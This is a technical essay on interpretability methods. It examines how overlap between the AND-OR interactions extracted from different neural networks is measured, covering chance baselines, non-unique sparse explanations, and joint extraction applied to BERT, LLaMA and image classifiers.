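Their bird classifiers provide weak evidence that small groups dominate. Groups of two or more parts made up only 20 to 32 percent of the total strength of the salient effects, so almost all the rest must have come from the eight single parts. If all eight are salient in B, every salient single part in A automatically counts as shared. If the strongest groups were also mostly single parts, raising A's threshold would push the overlap towards 100 percent. The upward trend in overlap is expected if networks agree on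 what matters most, but this simpler explanation would also account for it.

An order-matched comparison would separate the two explanations. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the numbers of salient groups of order $k$ in A and B. If each network's groups were random apart from their orders, the expected overlap would be

$$\frac{1}{|\Omega_A|}\sum_k \frac{a_k\,b_k}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

This requires no further runs of the networks, since the salient sets already contain the counts. Researchers could get the same average by shuffling the names of B's parts, so that "nose" might become "chin", and recomputing the overlap many times. Shuffling also shows how much the chance overlap varies, while preserving how B's groups share variables with each other.

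The meaning of a measured overlap depends heavily on how much overlap would occur by chance. An overlap of 61 percent is 54 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement if chance overlap is 16 percent, but only 22 percent of the way if chance overlap is 50 percent. Reporting observed and expected overlap separately for each order would be more informative, because a high overall figure could hide near-random agreement on groups of three or more inputs.

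The correction can also remove real similarity between the networks. Eyeglasses affect the area around the eyes, so two classifiers might correctly rely mostly on single parts, and the order-matched comparison would attribute their shared preference for small groups to chance. For single parts, checking whether the effects have the same signs and similar sizes in both networks would make more sense than counting how many pass a threshold.

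### How thresholds, baselines and parts change the overlap

A threshold defined as a share of the strongest effect depends heavily on that one effect. If B's strongest effect grows from 4 to 20 and its other effects stay the same, its 5 percent threshold rises from 0.2 to 1.0. Groups with effects of 0.5 then drop out of $\Omega_B$, and the overlap from A's side can fall. A weaker maximum lets more of B's groups into $\Omega_B$, which raises both the measured overlap and the overlap expected by chance. Using the same number of top groups from each network would avoid this, but it would give a network with ten important groups and a network with fifty sets of equal size.

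The two networks must use the same baseline values so that they are compared on the same masked inputs, but a shared baseline can also raise the overlap. In the digit task, the baseline is zero, the value of the black background, so hiding part of a digit erases a piece of the stroke. What remains still looks like a drawing, so there is some reason to expect two good classifiers to respond to it alike. In a photograph of a face, average pixel values leave a strange smooth patch. If both networks react to the patch in the same way, that would raise the overlap, much as blacked-out regions could for the brain-scan classifiers. If one network responds to the patch as it would to skin and the other as it would to the edge of a pair of glasses, their interactions on masked faces may differ even though they use unmasked faces in the same way.

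Ren and colleagues showed that even small changes to the baseline can matter. They started from average values and adjusted them to make the effects sparser, limiting the squared change to 1 percent of each variable's variance. On the television news data, the adjusted baselines usually left fewer strong effects than the averages did. Li and Zhang used one baseline rule per task, so they did not measure how much their overlap ratios would change under another reasonable rule.

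The choice of parts affects the measured overlap because features within the same part can't be told apart. Suppose one network detects glasses from the frame and another from reflections in the lenses. If both features lie within the part marked "left eye", the two networks have the same single-part effect and appear to agree. Finer parts would separate the two features. A misplaced boundary can also lower the overlap. If it cuts the frame in two, an effect that could belong to one part may split into a pair effect and smaller effects for each half, in proportions that can differ between networks.

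Averaging over backgrounds can also hide differences. If a group has an effect of +1 with the background masked and −1 with it visible, and the effect changes steadily in between, the average is zero. A bird classifier could depend on the combination of wing and sky, and the results would not show it.

Li and Zhang also used an algorithm, instead of hand-drawn parts, to divide faces into patches of similar colour, then extracted interactions from a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34. The effects remained sparse, and some of the salient groups looked meaningful, such as the two eyes together. They did not measure overlap between the networks in this test. Repeating the overlap test with several automatic divisions of the same image would show whether the agreement depends on the hand-drawn parts.

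### Tic-tac-toe and the winning lines

Tic-tac-toe is the only one of the six tasks with a fully known rule, so we can use it to check whether the extracted groups are correct. The data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991), which contains all 958 boards on which a game can end when X moves first. X has won on about 65.3 percent of them (Aha, *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame database*, 1991). *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) points out that a simple formula with eight clauses expresses the rule. Each clause requires X to hold all three squares of one line, and X wins if at least one clause is true.

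The squares of a tic-tac-toe board are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row. On one board, X holds the middle row (squares 4, 5 and 6) and O holds squares 1 and 2. The output is 1 if X has a complete line and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is a blank square. The output is 1 only when all three X squares are visible, so the only AND interaction is $\{4,5,6\}$, with an effect of 1. A board with two winning lines has three interactions: +1 for each line, and −1 for all the squares of both lines together, which corrects the double counting.

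A network can classify 942 of the 958 boards correctly (98.33 percent) by counting marks, without using lines at all. X moves first, so X has one more mark than O when X wins, and the two have equal numbers when O wins. The rule "X wins if it has more marks" is wrong only on the 16 draws, where the board is full and X also has one more mark.

*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (2021) reports the same accuracy, 98.33 percent, for logistic regression, which adds up separate contributions from the squares and can't represent a line. The match strongly suggests that the model had learned to count marks.

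On the example board, the two rules have no interactions in common:

| Rule | Interactions | Output on the full board |
|---|---|---|
| X has a complete line | $\{4,5,6\}$: +1 | 1 |
| Number of X marks minus number of O marks | $\{4\},\{5\},\{6\}$: +1 each; $\{1\},\{2\}$: −1 each | 1 |

If two networks both learned to count, their overlap would be 100 percent, but none of their shared groups would be a winning line. High overlap can therefore mean that networks learned the same regularity in the dataset instead of the true rule, even when that rule is available and simple.

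Li and Zhang's networks scored 100 percent, so they must have done more than count, because counting doesn't distinguish the 16 draws from full boards on which X has won. But a network could still rely mainly on counting and use lines only for the difficult cases. The reported 20 to 80 salient groups per input are many more than the one or three that the exact rule requires, so most of the groups in these networks are probably not winning lines. However, the output is a log-odds score, so a network might follow the rule perfectly and still have extra interactions because it is more confident about some wins than others.

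It is unclear from the published results how well the groups match the lines. Li and Zhang divide the boards X won into eight types, one for each line, and plot the effects of individual groups for two types, wins in the middle row and in the right-hand column. They find that a group usually has a similar effect from board to board. A more direct test would take every board with a single winning line and check how often that line ranks among the strongest groups in both networks. Other sets of three X squares on the same board would make a good control because they have the same order and marks but don't win the game.

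The baseline also raises the overlap expected by chance. The networks receive 1 for X, −1 for O and 0 for a blank, and masking a square replaces its value with that square's average over the dataset. X has one extra mark on 642 of the 958 boards, so the average over all squares is about 0.07. A masked square is therefore almost the same as a blank one, and masking a blank square changes very little. On the five-mark board above, this leaves about $2^5=32$ groups that could have sizeable effects, instead of 512. If 20 of those 32 were salient in B, random groups drawn from the 32 would have an expected overlap of 62.5 percent.

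Researchers could also choose boards on which the true rule and an accidental pattern give different answers. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) does this with a training set of ten boards and their rotations and reflections, 76 in all. With so few examples, the positions of the marks correlate with the outcome by accident. The study counts the Xs, Os and blanks in the centre, corners and edges, and uses these nine counts to find test boards whose layout favours the wrong answer, giving 195 wins and 112 non-wins. Extracting interactions from two networks on such boards would help show whether their shared groups are winning lines or traces of the same accidental pattern.

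The method can recover the correct groups when a network has learned them. Ren and colleagues trained five-layer networks to reproduce functions built from known AND and OR combinations, then compared each function's true groups with an equal number of the strongest extracted groups. The number of groups in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.97 for MLP-5 and 0.98 for ResMLP-5. Two networks that both match the true groups this closely must share nearly all of them. This is good evidence that a task can produce overlap, although these functions were built from the kind of structure the method is designed to extract. It is harder to tell whether the same happens on photographs, where nobody knows the true groups.

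### Noisy data and an easy shortcut

If shared interactions come from regularities in the task, weakening those regularities should make interactions less consistent. Li and Zhang tested this by corrupting the wifi data in two ways and training a separate MLP-5 on each corrupted version. In one series, they gave random labels to a growing share of the training examples. In the other, they replaced each input $x$ with $(1-\delta)x+\delta\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is normally distributed noise and $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1.

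Both experiments measured consistency across inputs to a single network, not between networks. The first measure was the share of each input's salient groups that appeared in a "dictionary" of groups for a category. The second recorded how consistently a group pushed the output in the same direction across inputs from one category. Both measures fell as the labels or the inputs became noisier.

These results fit the idea that regular data produce regular interactions, but they bear only indirectly on overlap between networks, because one network could use the same groups on every input while another consistently used a completely different set. The measures also have high baselines. For clean data, Li and Zhang report that dictionaries of 40 to 150 groups cover more than 60 to 80 percent of the salient groups. An eight-part input has only 256 possible groups, so 150 chosen at random would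 cover 59 percent. The direction measure can't fall below 0.5, and a group that is salient on only one input automatically scores 1, though weighting by frequency reduces the influence of these rare groups.

Training pairs of networks on the noisy data would make this a test of overlap. Two networks trained on entirely random labels, assigned differently for each, would share no learnable relationship between inputs and labels. Any overlap would have to come from the inputs, the architecture, the training procedure or the extraction method. That overlap would be a better estimate of chance than drawing groups at random, because it would include any bias towards small groups that the networks develop without a real task. Giving both networks the same random labels would show how much overlap comes from memorising the same examples.

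The third experiment kept the labels accurate but made the task too easy. Li and Zhang recoloured the bird images so that every bird was blue and every background image was red. A network could now classify the images by colour alone. They measured what share of the total strength of the salient effects came from groups of two or more parts:

| Training images | VGG-13 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
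| Original | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Recoloured | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

All three networks almost stopped combining parts. Li and Zhang present this as a case in which networks don't learn transferable concepts, but they didn't measure the overlap between the three networks, which might well have increased. A blue wing or a blue tail alone is evidence of a bird. Two classifiers that rely on colour could share nearly all their salient groups because there are only eight single parts, and replacing the bird with a blue teapot might make little difference to either.

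## Why one network can yield several different sets of interactions

Chen and colleagues extracted AND and OR interactions twice from the same BERT model on the same input. The two lists of the 100 strongest AND interactions shared only about 11 percent of their interactions, although the runs differed only in the starting values of the search for a sparse explanation. Extracting AND interactions alone would have given identical lists, because the model's outputs on the masked inputs determine them. Adding OR interactions causes the disagreement, because each output can then be divided between AND and OR interactions in different ways.

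### One free number for each masked input

Chen and colleagues write the division of the output on a masked input $x_T$ as

$$v_{\mathrm{and}}(x_T)=0.5\,v(x_T)+\gamma_T,\qquad v_{\mathrm{or}}(x_T)=0.5\,v(x_T)-\gamma_T.$$

The number $\gamma_T$ moves part of the output from the OR side to the AND side, or the other way if it is negative. The AND formula then gives the AND interactions from $v_{\mathrm{and}}$, and the OR formula gives the OR interactions from $v_{\mathrm{or}}$. Each set reproduces its own part exactly, and the two parts add up to $v(x_T)$ because $\gamma_T$ cancels. Every choice of $\gamma$ therefore reproduces all the network's outputs exactly. With ten words there are 1,024 of these free numbers, and we can't use the outputs to decide which choice of them is right.

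Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a function of five variables, each 1 when visible and 0 when hidden:

$$f=(x_4\vee x_5)+x_3x_4+x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3.$$

Here $\vee$ means OR, and a product means AND because it is 1 only when all its variables are visible. As written, the function has three AND interactions and one OR interaction, each with an effect of 1. But $x_4\vee x_5$ equals $x_4+x_5-x_4x_5$, so six AND interactions describe the same function: $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $\{3,4\}$, $\{4\}$ and $\{5\}$ with an effect of 1, and $\{4,5\}$ with an effect of −1. The function can also be divided by using only OR terms, or by setting every $\gamma_T$ to zero, which gives half of each output to each side.

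| Division | Interactions | Total absolute effect | $\gamma$ on the full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AND, one OR | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| AND only | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OR only | 10 | 14 | −2 |
| Half and half | 16 | 10 | 0 |

All four sets reproduce $f$ on all 32 masked inputs. The pair $\{4,5\}$ is an OR term with a positive effect in the first set and an AND term with a negative effect in the second.

### Choosing the sparsest division

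Separate extraction, which Li and Zhang introduced, handles each network on its own and picks the division with the smallest total absolute effect:

$$\min_{\gamma}\ \sum_S |I_{\mathrm{and}}(S)|+\sum_S |I_{\mathrm{or}}(S)|.$$

The reasoning is that, by Occam's razor, the simplest explanation is the most likely to describe what the network does. The total absolute effect is a proxy for the number of interactions, which is much harder to minimise directly.

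For the toy function this works well. Every interaction is active on the full input, so the effects must add up to $v(x_N)-v(x_\emptyset)$, which is 4. Their absolute values can't add up to less than that, so the first division in the table is as sparse as possible. It is also the only one that reaches 4. Any negative effect would push the sum of absolute values above 4, so a division that reaches 4 can't have any. The function is 0 when $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ is the only visible variable, which rules out OR terms containing those variables. It is 1 when $x_4$, $x_5$ or both are visible, and without negative effects only $x_4\vee x_5$ fits that. The remaining AND terms then follow from the other outputs.

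### Ties between equally sparse explanations

Most functions aren't so convenient. The simplest tie involves a single variable. An AND interaction of one word is active when that word is visible, and so is an OR interaction of the same word, so the two are the same thing under different names. Suppose a word raises the output by 2. With the constant left out, the total to minimise is

$$|1+\gamma|+|1-\gamma|,$$

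which equals 2 for every $\gamma$ between −1 and 1. The word's effect can be all AND, all OR or any mixture of the two. A search that starts at $\gamma=0$ stays there and reports an effect of 1 in each list. One that starts at $\gamma=3$ moves down to $\gamma=1$ and reports an AND effect of 2 and no OR effect. Both have found the minimum.

This kind of tie is easy to repair by adding the two single-word effects together before comparing lists, and it affects at most ten groups in a ten-word input. Other ties change which words are grouped together. For example, because $x_1+x_2$ equals $x_1x_2+(x_1\vee x_2)$, two single-word effects of 1 can be replaced by an AND pair and an OR pair, each with an effect of 1, and the total is still 2.

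The two-word example from the beginning, with outputs of 0, 0.5, 0.2 and 2.0, has a tie of this kind:

| Explanation | {1} | {2} | {1, 2}, AND | {1, 2}, OR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Both explanations reproduce all four outputs, have the smallest possible total and use three interactions, so counting interactions wouldn't distinguish them either. In the first explanation, the second word has an effect of its own. In the second, it contributes only through the two pair terms, and the OR term accounts for its effect when it is visible alone. At the 5 percent threshold, the explanations would share two of their three interactions, a 67 percent overlap, even though both describe the same network.

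When two words both raise the output, the groups and their effects are uniquely determined only in special cases, such as when one word has no effect by itself or adds nothing once the other is visible. The film review with two interchangeable adjectives is an example of the second case, except that its adjectives lower the output, and its single OR term is the unique sparsest explanation. When the words are only partly redundant, which is probably more common in real text, several explanations can tie for sparsest.

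### The repeat test on BERT

Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice with two sizes of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They drew the starting values of $\gamma$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ran separate extraction, and repeated the extraction with a new draw. From each run they kept the 100 strongest interactions of each type, AND and OR.

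| Network | Agreement between runs, AND | Agreement between runs, OR |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.90% | 16.18% |
| BERT-large | 17.84% | 20.90% |

Their text summarises this as "only 21% overlap", which is the highest of the four figures. The average is about 16 percent.

Even an overlap of 16 percent is close to chance. Chen and colleagues use ten words from longer sentences, so two random lists of 100 groups would share about 9.8 percent of their groups, only slightly less than the two AND lists for BERT-base share.

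A list of 100 probably includes many weak interactions whose ranking is close to arbitrary, which would lower the agreement. But if both runs had found the same 30 strong AND interactions and filled the other 70 places at random, they would have agreed on about 35 percent. The two BERT-base runs shared only about 11 AND groups, including any that matched by chance, so unless BERT-base has very few strong AND interactions, the runs must also have disagreed about some of the strong ones. Chen and colleagues show an example from BERT-large in which even the five strongest interactions depend on the starting values.

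The test is harsher than normal practice because, as Li and Zhang note, researchers usually start with every $\gamma_T$ at zero. A deterministic search from that point would return the same list every time, but the list would not necessarily be correct, because a different and equally reasonable starting point might have led to another one.

### Local minima are not the cause

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the search getting stuck in different local minima "with similar loss values". However, the objective is convex, so all its local minima must have the same loss.

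Each interaction is a sum of outputs and $\gamma$ values with fixed coefficients. Along any straight line through the space of possible $\gamma$ values, its absolute value is therefore either constant or V-shaped. A sum of such shapes can have corners and flat stretches, but it can't rise and then fall again. If $L(\gamma)$ is the total absolute effect, then for any two choices $p$ and $q$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

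$$L\big((1-t)p+tq\big)\le(1-t)L(p)+tL(q).$$

Every local minimum is also a global one. Suppose a search stopped at $p$ although $q$ has a lower total. By the inequality, even a tiny step from $p$ towards $q$ reduces the total, so $p$ was not a local minimum.

In practice, the method also allows a small error in each output. Li and Zhang suggest a limit of 5 percent of the gap between the fully visible and fully masked outputs, Chen and colleagues use 2 percent, and Lou and colleagues use 1 percent for language models. The errors enter the formulas in the same way as $\gamma$, and each is confined to an interval, so the problem stays convex. But they give the search more freedom, especially for large groups. For example, a 2 percent error on each output could change the effect of an eight-word group by up to five times the whole gap.

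The only remaining explanations for the disagreement between runs are that both reached the minimum and found different tied solutions, or that at least one stopped too early.

Ties are well understood mathematically because statisticians use a close relative of this objective, the lasso, which fits data with a weighted sum of variables while penalising the total absolute weight. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, proves that the lasso has either one solution or infinitely many, since any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The same is true here. For example, every weighted average of the two explanations in the two-word table also has a total of 2.0.

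The lasso allows some error in the fit, while separate extraction in its basic form requires an exact one. *The Geometry of Uniqueness, Sparsity and Clustering in Penalized Estimation* (2020) shows that the condition for a unique solution carries over to the exact version, and that almost all tables of continuous measurements satisfy it. Tibshirani points out that ties become a real concern when the variables are discrete. Interactions are an extreme case because each one is either active or inactive on a masked input, so its column in the table contains only zeros and ones. The AND and OR columns for a single word are identical.

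### Telling ties from unfinished searches

A linear program would settle which explanation is right, because solvers can find its exact minimum and confirm that nothing lower exists. Separate extraction can be written in this form by giving each interaction its own upper limit $s$, requiring its effect to lie between $-s$ and $s$, and minimising the sum of the limits. Ten words require 1,024 values of $\gamma$ and about 2,000 limits, which is manageable. The differences between the two runs would be ties if both had the minimum total, but any run with a higher total had not finished.

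Even without a solver, we can tell that at least one search was unfinished if two runs give the same interaction opposite signs, counting AND and OR interactions separately. Suppose an interaction has an effect of 0.6 in one run and −0.4 in the other. Averaging the $\gamma$ values from the two runs gives it an effect of 0.1, while the average of its two absolute effects is 0.5. The total absolute effect at the midpoint is therefore lower than the average of the two runs' totals, which is impossible if both runs had reached the minimum. Tibshirani also proves for the lasso that tied solutions never have opposite signs.

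Unfinished searches are a serious possibility because the random starting values were so far from any sparse explanation. Independent noise grows with the size of the group, so starting values with a standard deviation of 1 give a ten-word AND interaction a standard deviation of 32. For a ten-word input, the total absolute effect over all the groups would be roughly 10,700 at the start. The lower limit on this total is the gap between the fully visible and fully masked outputs, which is usually only a few units of log-odds. The search has to remove nearly all of this noise, and a rule that stops when progress slows, like the one Lou and colleagues use, could leave some behind.

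The agreement figures suggest that the searches changed the lists considerably. If the starting noise had survived untouched, the strongest 100 groups in each run would mostly contain six to eight words. There are relatively few groups of eight or more, so two such lists would agree on about 28 percent by chance, more than any of the four figures for BERT. The searches may still have stopped before finishing, and ties may well account for much of the disagreement. The published totals are described only as similar, which fits either explanation.

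If ties are the main cause, Tibshirani's approach gives a way to handle them. With the total held at its minimum, two more linear programs find the smallest and largest effect that an interaction can have in any of the tied solutions. He calls a variable *indispensable* if this range excludes zero and *dispensable* otherwise. In the two-word example, after combining the AND and OR effects of single words, the first word ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 and the AND pair from 1.3 to 1.5, so both are indispensable. The second word and the OR pair each range from 0 to 0.2, so both are dispensable. Comparing only indispensable interactions between networks would remove the disagreements that come from arbitrary choices among ties. *Necessary and sufficient conditions of solution uniqueness in ℓ1 minimization* (2012) gives an exact condition for whether a particular solution is the only one, which can be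 used to check a whole explanation at once.

### Consequences for comparing networks

If two extractions from one network agree on 11 percent of their groups, two perfect copies of that network would also agree on about 11 percent when each extraction starts at random. A similar figure for two separate networks would therefore not be evidence that they differ. The overlap between networks should be compared with the overlap between repeated extractions from each network alone, using the same rules for starting values, stopping and salience. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, cite the sensitivity to $\gamma$ as their reason for extracting interactions jointly when they compare a network with a version that has some parameters removed.

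Chen and colleagues also extracted interactions separately from BERT-base and BERT-large for one input sentence, and found that the two networks shared 16 of their 50 strongest (32 percent). That overlap is higher than either network had with itself in the repeat test, but the comparison is rough because it rests on one sentence and a shorter list that combined AND and OR interactions. If both extractions began from the same starting values, that could explain the higher overlap, because a common start can lead both searches to similar choices among tied solutions.

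Whether sharing starting values between networks is a problem depends on the values. Zero is reasonable because it initially gives every AND interaction half the effect it would have without OR terms, so any early agreement comes from the networks' outputs. Two identical networks would also get identical interactions, as they should. Sharing random values is much riskier. It adds the same noise to both networks, and if the searches stop early, the remaining noise will look like shared interactions between large groups of words. The procedure that Lou and colleagues publish for language models doesn't specify the starting values, so it is hard to judge how much they contribute to the overlap.

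Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers train these small networks to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", ideally ones that people can interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched each feature to its closest counterpart and counted it as shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction. Two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their features when trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent when trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

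Paulo and Belrose also attribute the differences to local minima, and in their case the explanation is sound, because the objective for training an autoencoder is not convex. A linear program can find the sparsest AND-OR division but not the best autoencoder. Using the same starting values can also produce misleading results. Another study matched features between autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers of a model, but all of those autoencoders had started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive result probably depended on that.

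Unstable features can still be meaningful. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct a model's activity and predict its output. The unstable ones contribute little individually, but they reflect structure that reappears across seeds and that each autoencoder divides up differently. Tied interactions are similar. In the two-word example, the second word's effect of 0.2 and the OR pair's effect of 0.2 describe the same outputs differently, but a comparison that counts matching groups would treat them as a disagreement.

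## Extracting interactions jointly from several networks

Extracting interactions from each network separately can produce different interactions even for two identical networks, because several explanations can be equally sparse. Chen and colleagues propose choosing the AND-OR splits of several networks together, with an objective that penalizes one common interaction less than two different ones. The networks they tested shared more interactions under this method than under separate extraction. Some of that increase probably comes from the objective itself, but their experiments don't measure how much.

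### The algorithm

1. Choose eight to ten variables in the input and run every network on every masked version of it. For BERT, this means replacing the vector of each hidden token with the vector of a special token. BERT-base uses 768 numbers per token and BERT-large uses 1,024, so each network needs its own baseline vector.
2. Subtract a small error term from each output and split the rest into an AND part and an OR part. The number that sets the split for network $i$ on masked input $x_T$ is $\gamma_T^{(i)}=\bar\gamma_T+\hat\gamma_T^{(i)}$. All the networks have $\bar\gamma_T$ in common, and $\hat\gamma_T^{(i)}$ belongs to network $i$ alone.
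3. Compute the interactions from the two parts. Put the AND interactions in a matrix with one row per group and one column per network, and the OR interactions in a second matrix of the same shape.
4. Compute the loss given below.
5. Adjust the splits and error terms to reduce the loss, pull back any that exceed their limits, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling.
6. Keep the salient interactions of each network.

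The loss is

$$\sum_{S}\max_i\big|I^{(i)}_{\mathrm{and}}(S)\big|+\sum_{S}\max_i\big|I^{(i)}_{\mathrm{or}}(S)\big|+\alpha\sum_i\sum_S\Big(\big|I^{(i)}_{\mathrm{and}}(S)\big|+\big|I^{(i)}_{\mathrm{or}}(S)\big|\Big).$$

The first two sums count only the largest absolute value in each row. If one network has an effect of 1 for a group, the others can have effects of up to 1 for the same group without increasing these sums. The last sum counts every effect, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Without it, the weaker effects in a row would add nothing to the total, and the search could spread one network's effect over several rows where another network already has stronger ones.

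The error term has the 2 percent limit given earlier. The network-specific part of the split can be at most half the average gap between the fully visible and fully masked outputs, while the common part has no limit. Chen and colleagues justify the common part by assuming that well-trained networks have similar splits. This makes the search easier, but it nearly assumes what the experiments are supposed to show. A change in the common part changes a group's AND interaction by the same amount in every network, so an unfinished search can leave identical noise in all of them.

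For two networks, the method needs 2,048 model calls per input with ten variables and 512 with eight. Chen and colleagues report average times of 45 seconds per sentence for the two BERT models, 47 seconds for a pair of larger language models and 27 seconds per image for two image classifiers. Joint extraction doesn't seem much slower than separate extraction. Lou and colleagues need 30 to 60 seconds per prompt to find the sparsest split for a single model, not counting the model calls.

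### How the row penalty removes false disagreement

Suppose that one variable raises the output of both networks by 1. Because the two labels are interchangeable for a single variable, separate extraction may call the effect AND in network A and OR in network B. A comparison of the two lists would then count a disagreement where none exists. The row penalty makes this labelling twice as expensive as a consistent one:

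| Labelling | AND row (A, B) | OR row (A, B) | Row penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Same | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The sum of all absolute effects is 2 in both cases, so the $\alpha$ term is the same. More generally, if a fraction $a$ of the effect is AND in A and a fraction $b$ is AND in B, the row penalty is $1+|a-b|$. This is smallest whenever the two fractions are equal, whatever their value.

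A similar formula covers whole explanations. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. If $a_S$ and $b_S$ are the effects in A and B, and the sums run over AND and OR interactions alike, the loss for two networks is therefore

$$\left(\alpha+\tfrac12\right)\sum_S\big(|a_S|+|b_S|\big)+\tfrac12\sum_S\Big||a_S|-|b_S|\Big|.$$

The first term is the objective of separate extraction, summed over the two networks. The second penalises every difference in interaction strength between them. Two exact copies of a network can reach the minimum only if their interactions are identical, as they should be in a comparison. Separate extraction from random starting values does not guarantee this, as the repeated runs on BERT showed.

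The formula also has two drawbacks. It compares absolute values, so effects of +1 and −1 count as a perfect match. And it penalizes differences at every allowed value of $\alpha$. The weight of this penalty relative to the sparsity term is $1/(1+2\alpha)$, which falls from 1 at $\alpha=0$ to one third at $\alpha=1$.

### What Chen and colleagues found

The main experiments used three pairs of networks:

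| Networks | Task | Variables | Output explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base and BERT-large | Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | Up to 10 tokens in each of 200 sentences | Log-odds of the correct label |
| LLaMA and OPT-1.3B | Next word in a passage (SQuAD) | 10 words from roughly the first 30 | Log-odds of the most likely next word |
| ResNet-20 and VGG-16 | Is this handwritten digit a 3? (MNIST) | 8 patches of 3 × 3 pixels in each of 100 images | Score for "3" |

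The BERT models classified 91.3 and 93.3 percent of the reviews correctly, and both image networks reached 100 percent. Chen and colleagues used the two larger language models, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, without further training. For these models, they define the output as the log-odds of the word the network rates most likely. If the two models rated different words most likely and each was scored on its own word, the study would be comparing explanations of two different predictions.

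In all three tasks, the networks shared a larger fraction of their strongest interactions under joint extraction than under separate extraction. This held for both AND and OR interactions. Chen and colleagues included an error term in separate extraction too, so the error term alone doesn't explain the difference. They plot these results against the number of interactions kept and give the exact gain for only one example.

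The example is a review complaining that the film *The Ring* left the reviewer "cold and wet". For each BERT model, Chen and colleagues kept the 50 strongest of the 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions among ten tokens. The models shared 25 of these under joint extraction, up from 16 under separate extraction. The other 25 in each model differed even though the joint objective favoured common interactions.

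The two methods together identify 41 shared interactions for this sentence, and 19 of those are single tokens. Only 20 of the 2,048 candidates are single tokens, so the networks' tendency to use small groups of tokens must account for some of the overlap. A shared interaction can differ greatly in strength between networks. One containing all ten tokens had a strength of 0.24 in BERT-base and 1.38 in BERT-large.

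That group appears three times among the 41. It can appear at most twice per method, once as an AND and once as an OR interaction, so at least one of the three must be an OR interaction. An OR interaction of all ten tokens is active on every masked input except the one that hides all ten, so it may reflect how the networks react to that unusual input more than it reflects the review.

Low-order interactions were more likely to be shared than high-order ones in every pair. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) reports the same pattern for AND interactions of two networks trained for the same task. As before, noise alone would produce some of the decline in sharing at higher orders. Joint extraction doesn't remove this effect, although its error term may reduce it.

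Joint extraction improved the overlap more for the BERT models than for the larger language models. Chen and colleagues suggest that small models are less able to discard incorrect interactions, which then differ from model to model. They also compared LLaMA with Aquila-7B, another language model with about 7 billion parameters, and again found much more similarity than between the BERT models. Their explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of model also differ in task, text and output. Joint extraction may also have helped the large models less because separate extraction had already found most of their common interactions.

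Joint extraction made the interactions slightly less sparse, though most effects were still close to zero. Separate extraction is already designed to minimize each network's total absolute effect, so joint extraction can match that minimum only when the networks have equally sparse explanations that agree with each other.

Chen and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 on the BERT models. As $\alpha$ rose, the overlap fell, while the sparsity changed little. They take this as evidence that the row penalty works. The networks, sentences and masked outputs stayed the same, so it is also evidence that the measured overlap depends on $\alpha$, which is a setting of the method. They don't state which $\alpha$ they used for the main comparison, so it is hard to know how strongly the objective favoured overlap there.

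### How much of the overlap is built in

An objective that rewards overlap will tend to increase it, so finding more overlap with joint extraction is weak evidence that networks have more in common than separate extraction suggests. The best reply is that each network's interactions still add up to that network's own outputs, apart from the small error terms, whatever splits the search produces. Chen and colleagues point out that this holds even if the search stops before reaching the minimum. They also checked BERT-base on sentences of 15 tokens, using every token as a variable, and found that the salient interactions alone came close to the output on all 32,768 masked inputs.

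However, requiring explanations to fit the networks' outputs doesn't limit how many interactions they share. For any two networks A and B, any function $u$ of the masked inputs can serve as the AND part of both, with $v_A-u$ and $v_B-u$ as their OR parts. Both explanations then fit perfectly and have identical AND interactions, even if A classifies film reviews and B has random weights. The limit on the network-specific part will often allow this, because the two splits differ by only half the gap between the networks' outputs. The main obstacle is sparsity, since the OR parts may need many interactions.

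Sparsity doesn't always prevent artificial agreement either. Suppose network A adds 1 to its output for each of two visible words, while network B adds 1 only if both are visible:

| Words visible | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

With AND terms only, A has an effect of 1 for each word and none for the pair, while B has an effect of 1 for the pair alone, so they share no interactions. Extracting interactions from each network separately, with every $\gamma_T$ starting at zero, also yields none in common.

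Joint extraction gives a different answer because it can use one of the ties described earlier to turn A's two single-word effects into an AND pair and an OR pair, each with an effect of 1. The AND pair then matches B's only interaction, which lowers the row penalty from 3 to 2. This solution is the unique minimum for any positive $\alpha$. The networks now share an AND interaction, even though each word in A adds 1 whether or not the other is visible. The overlap is 50 percent for A and 100 percent for B.

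With $\alpha=0$, more solutions tie. B's single effect can become 0.5 for each word, 0.5 for the AND pair and −0.5 for the OR pair without increasing the objective. A's four strengths can all be 0.5. Every group would then count as shared unless the comparison also checked the signs.

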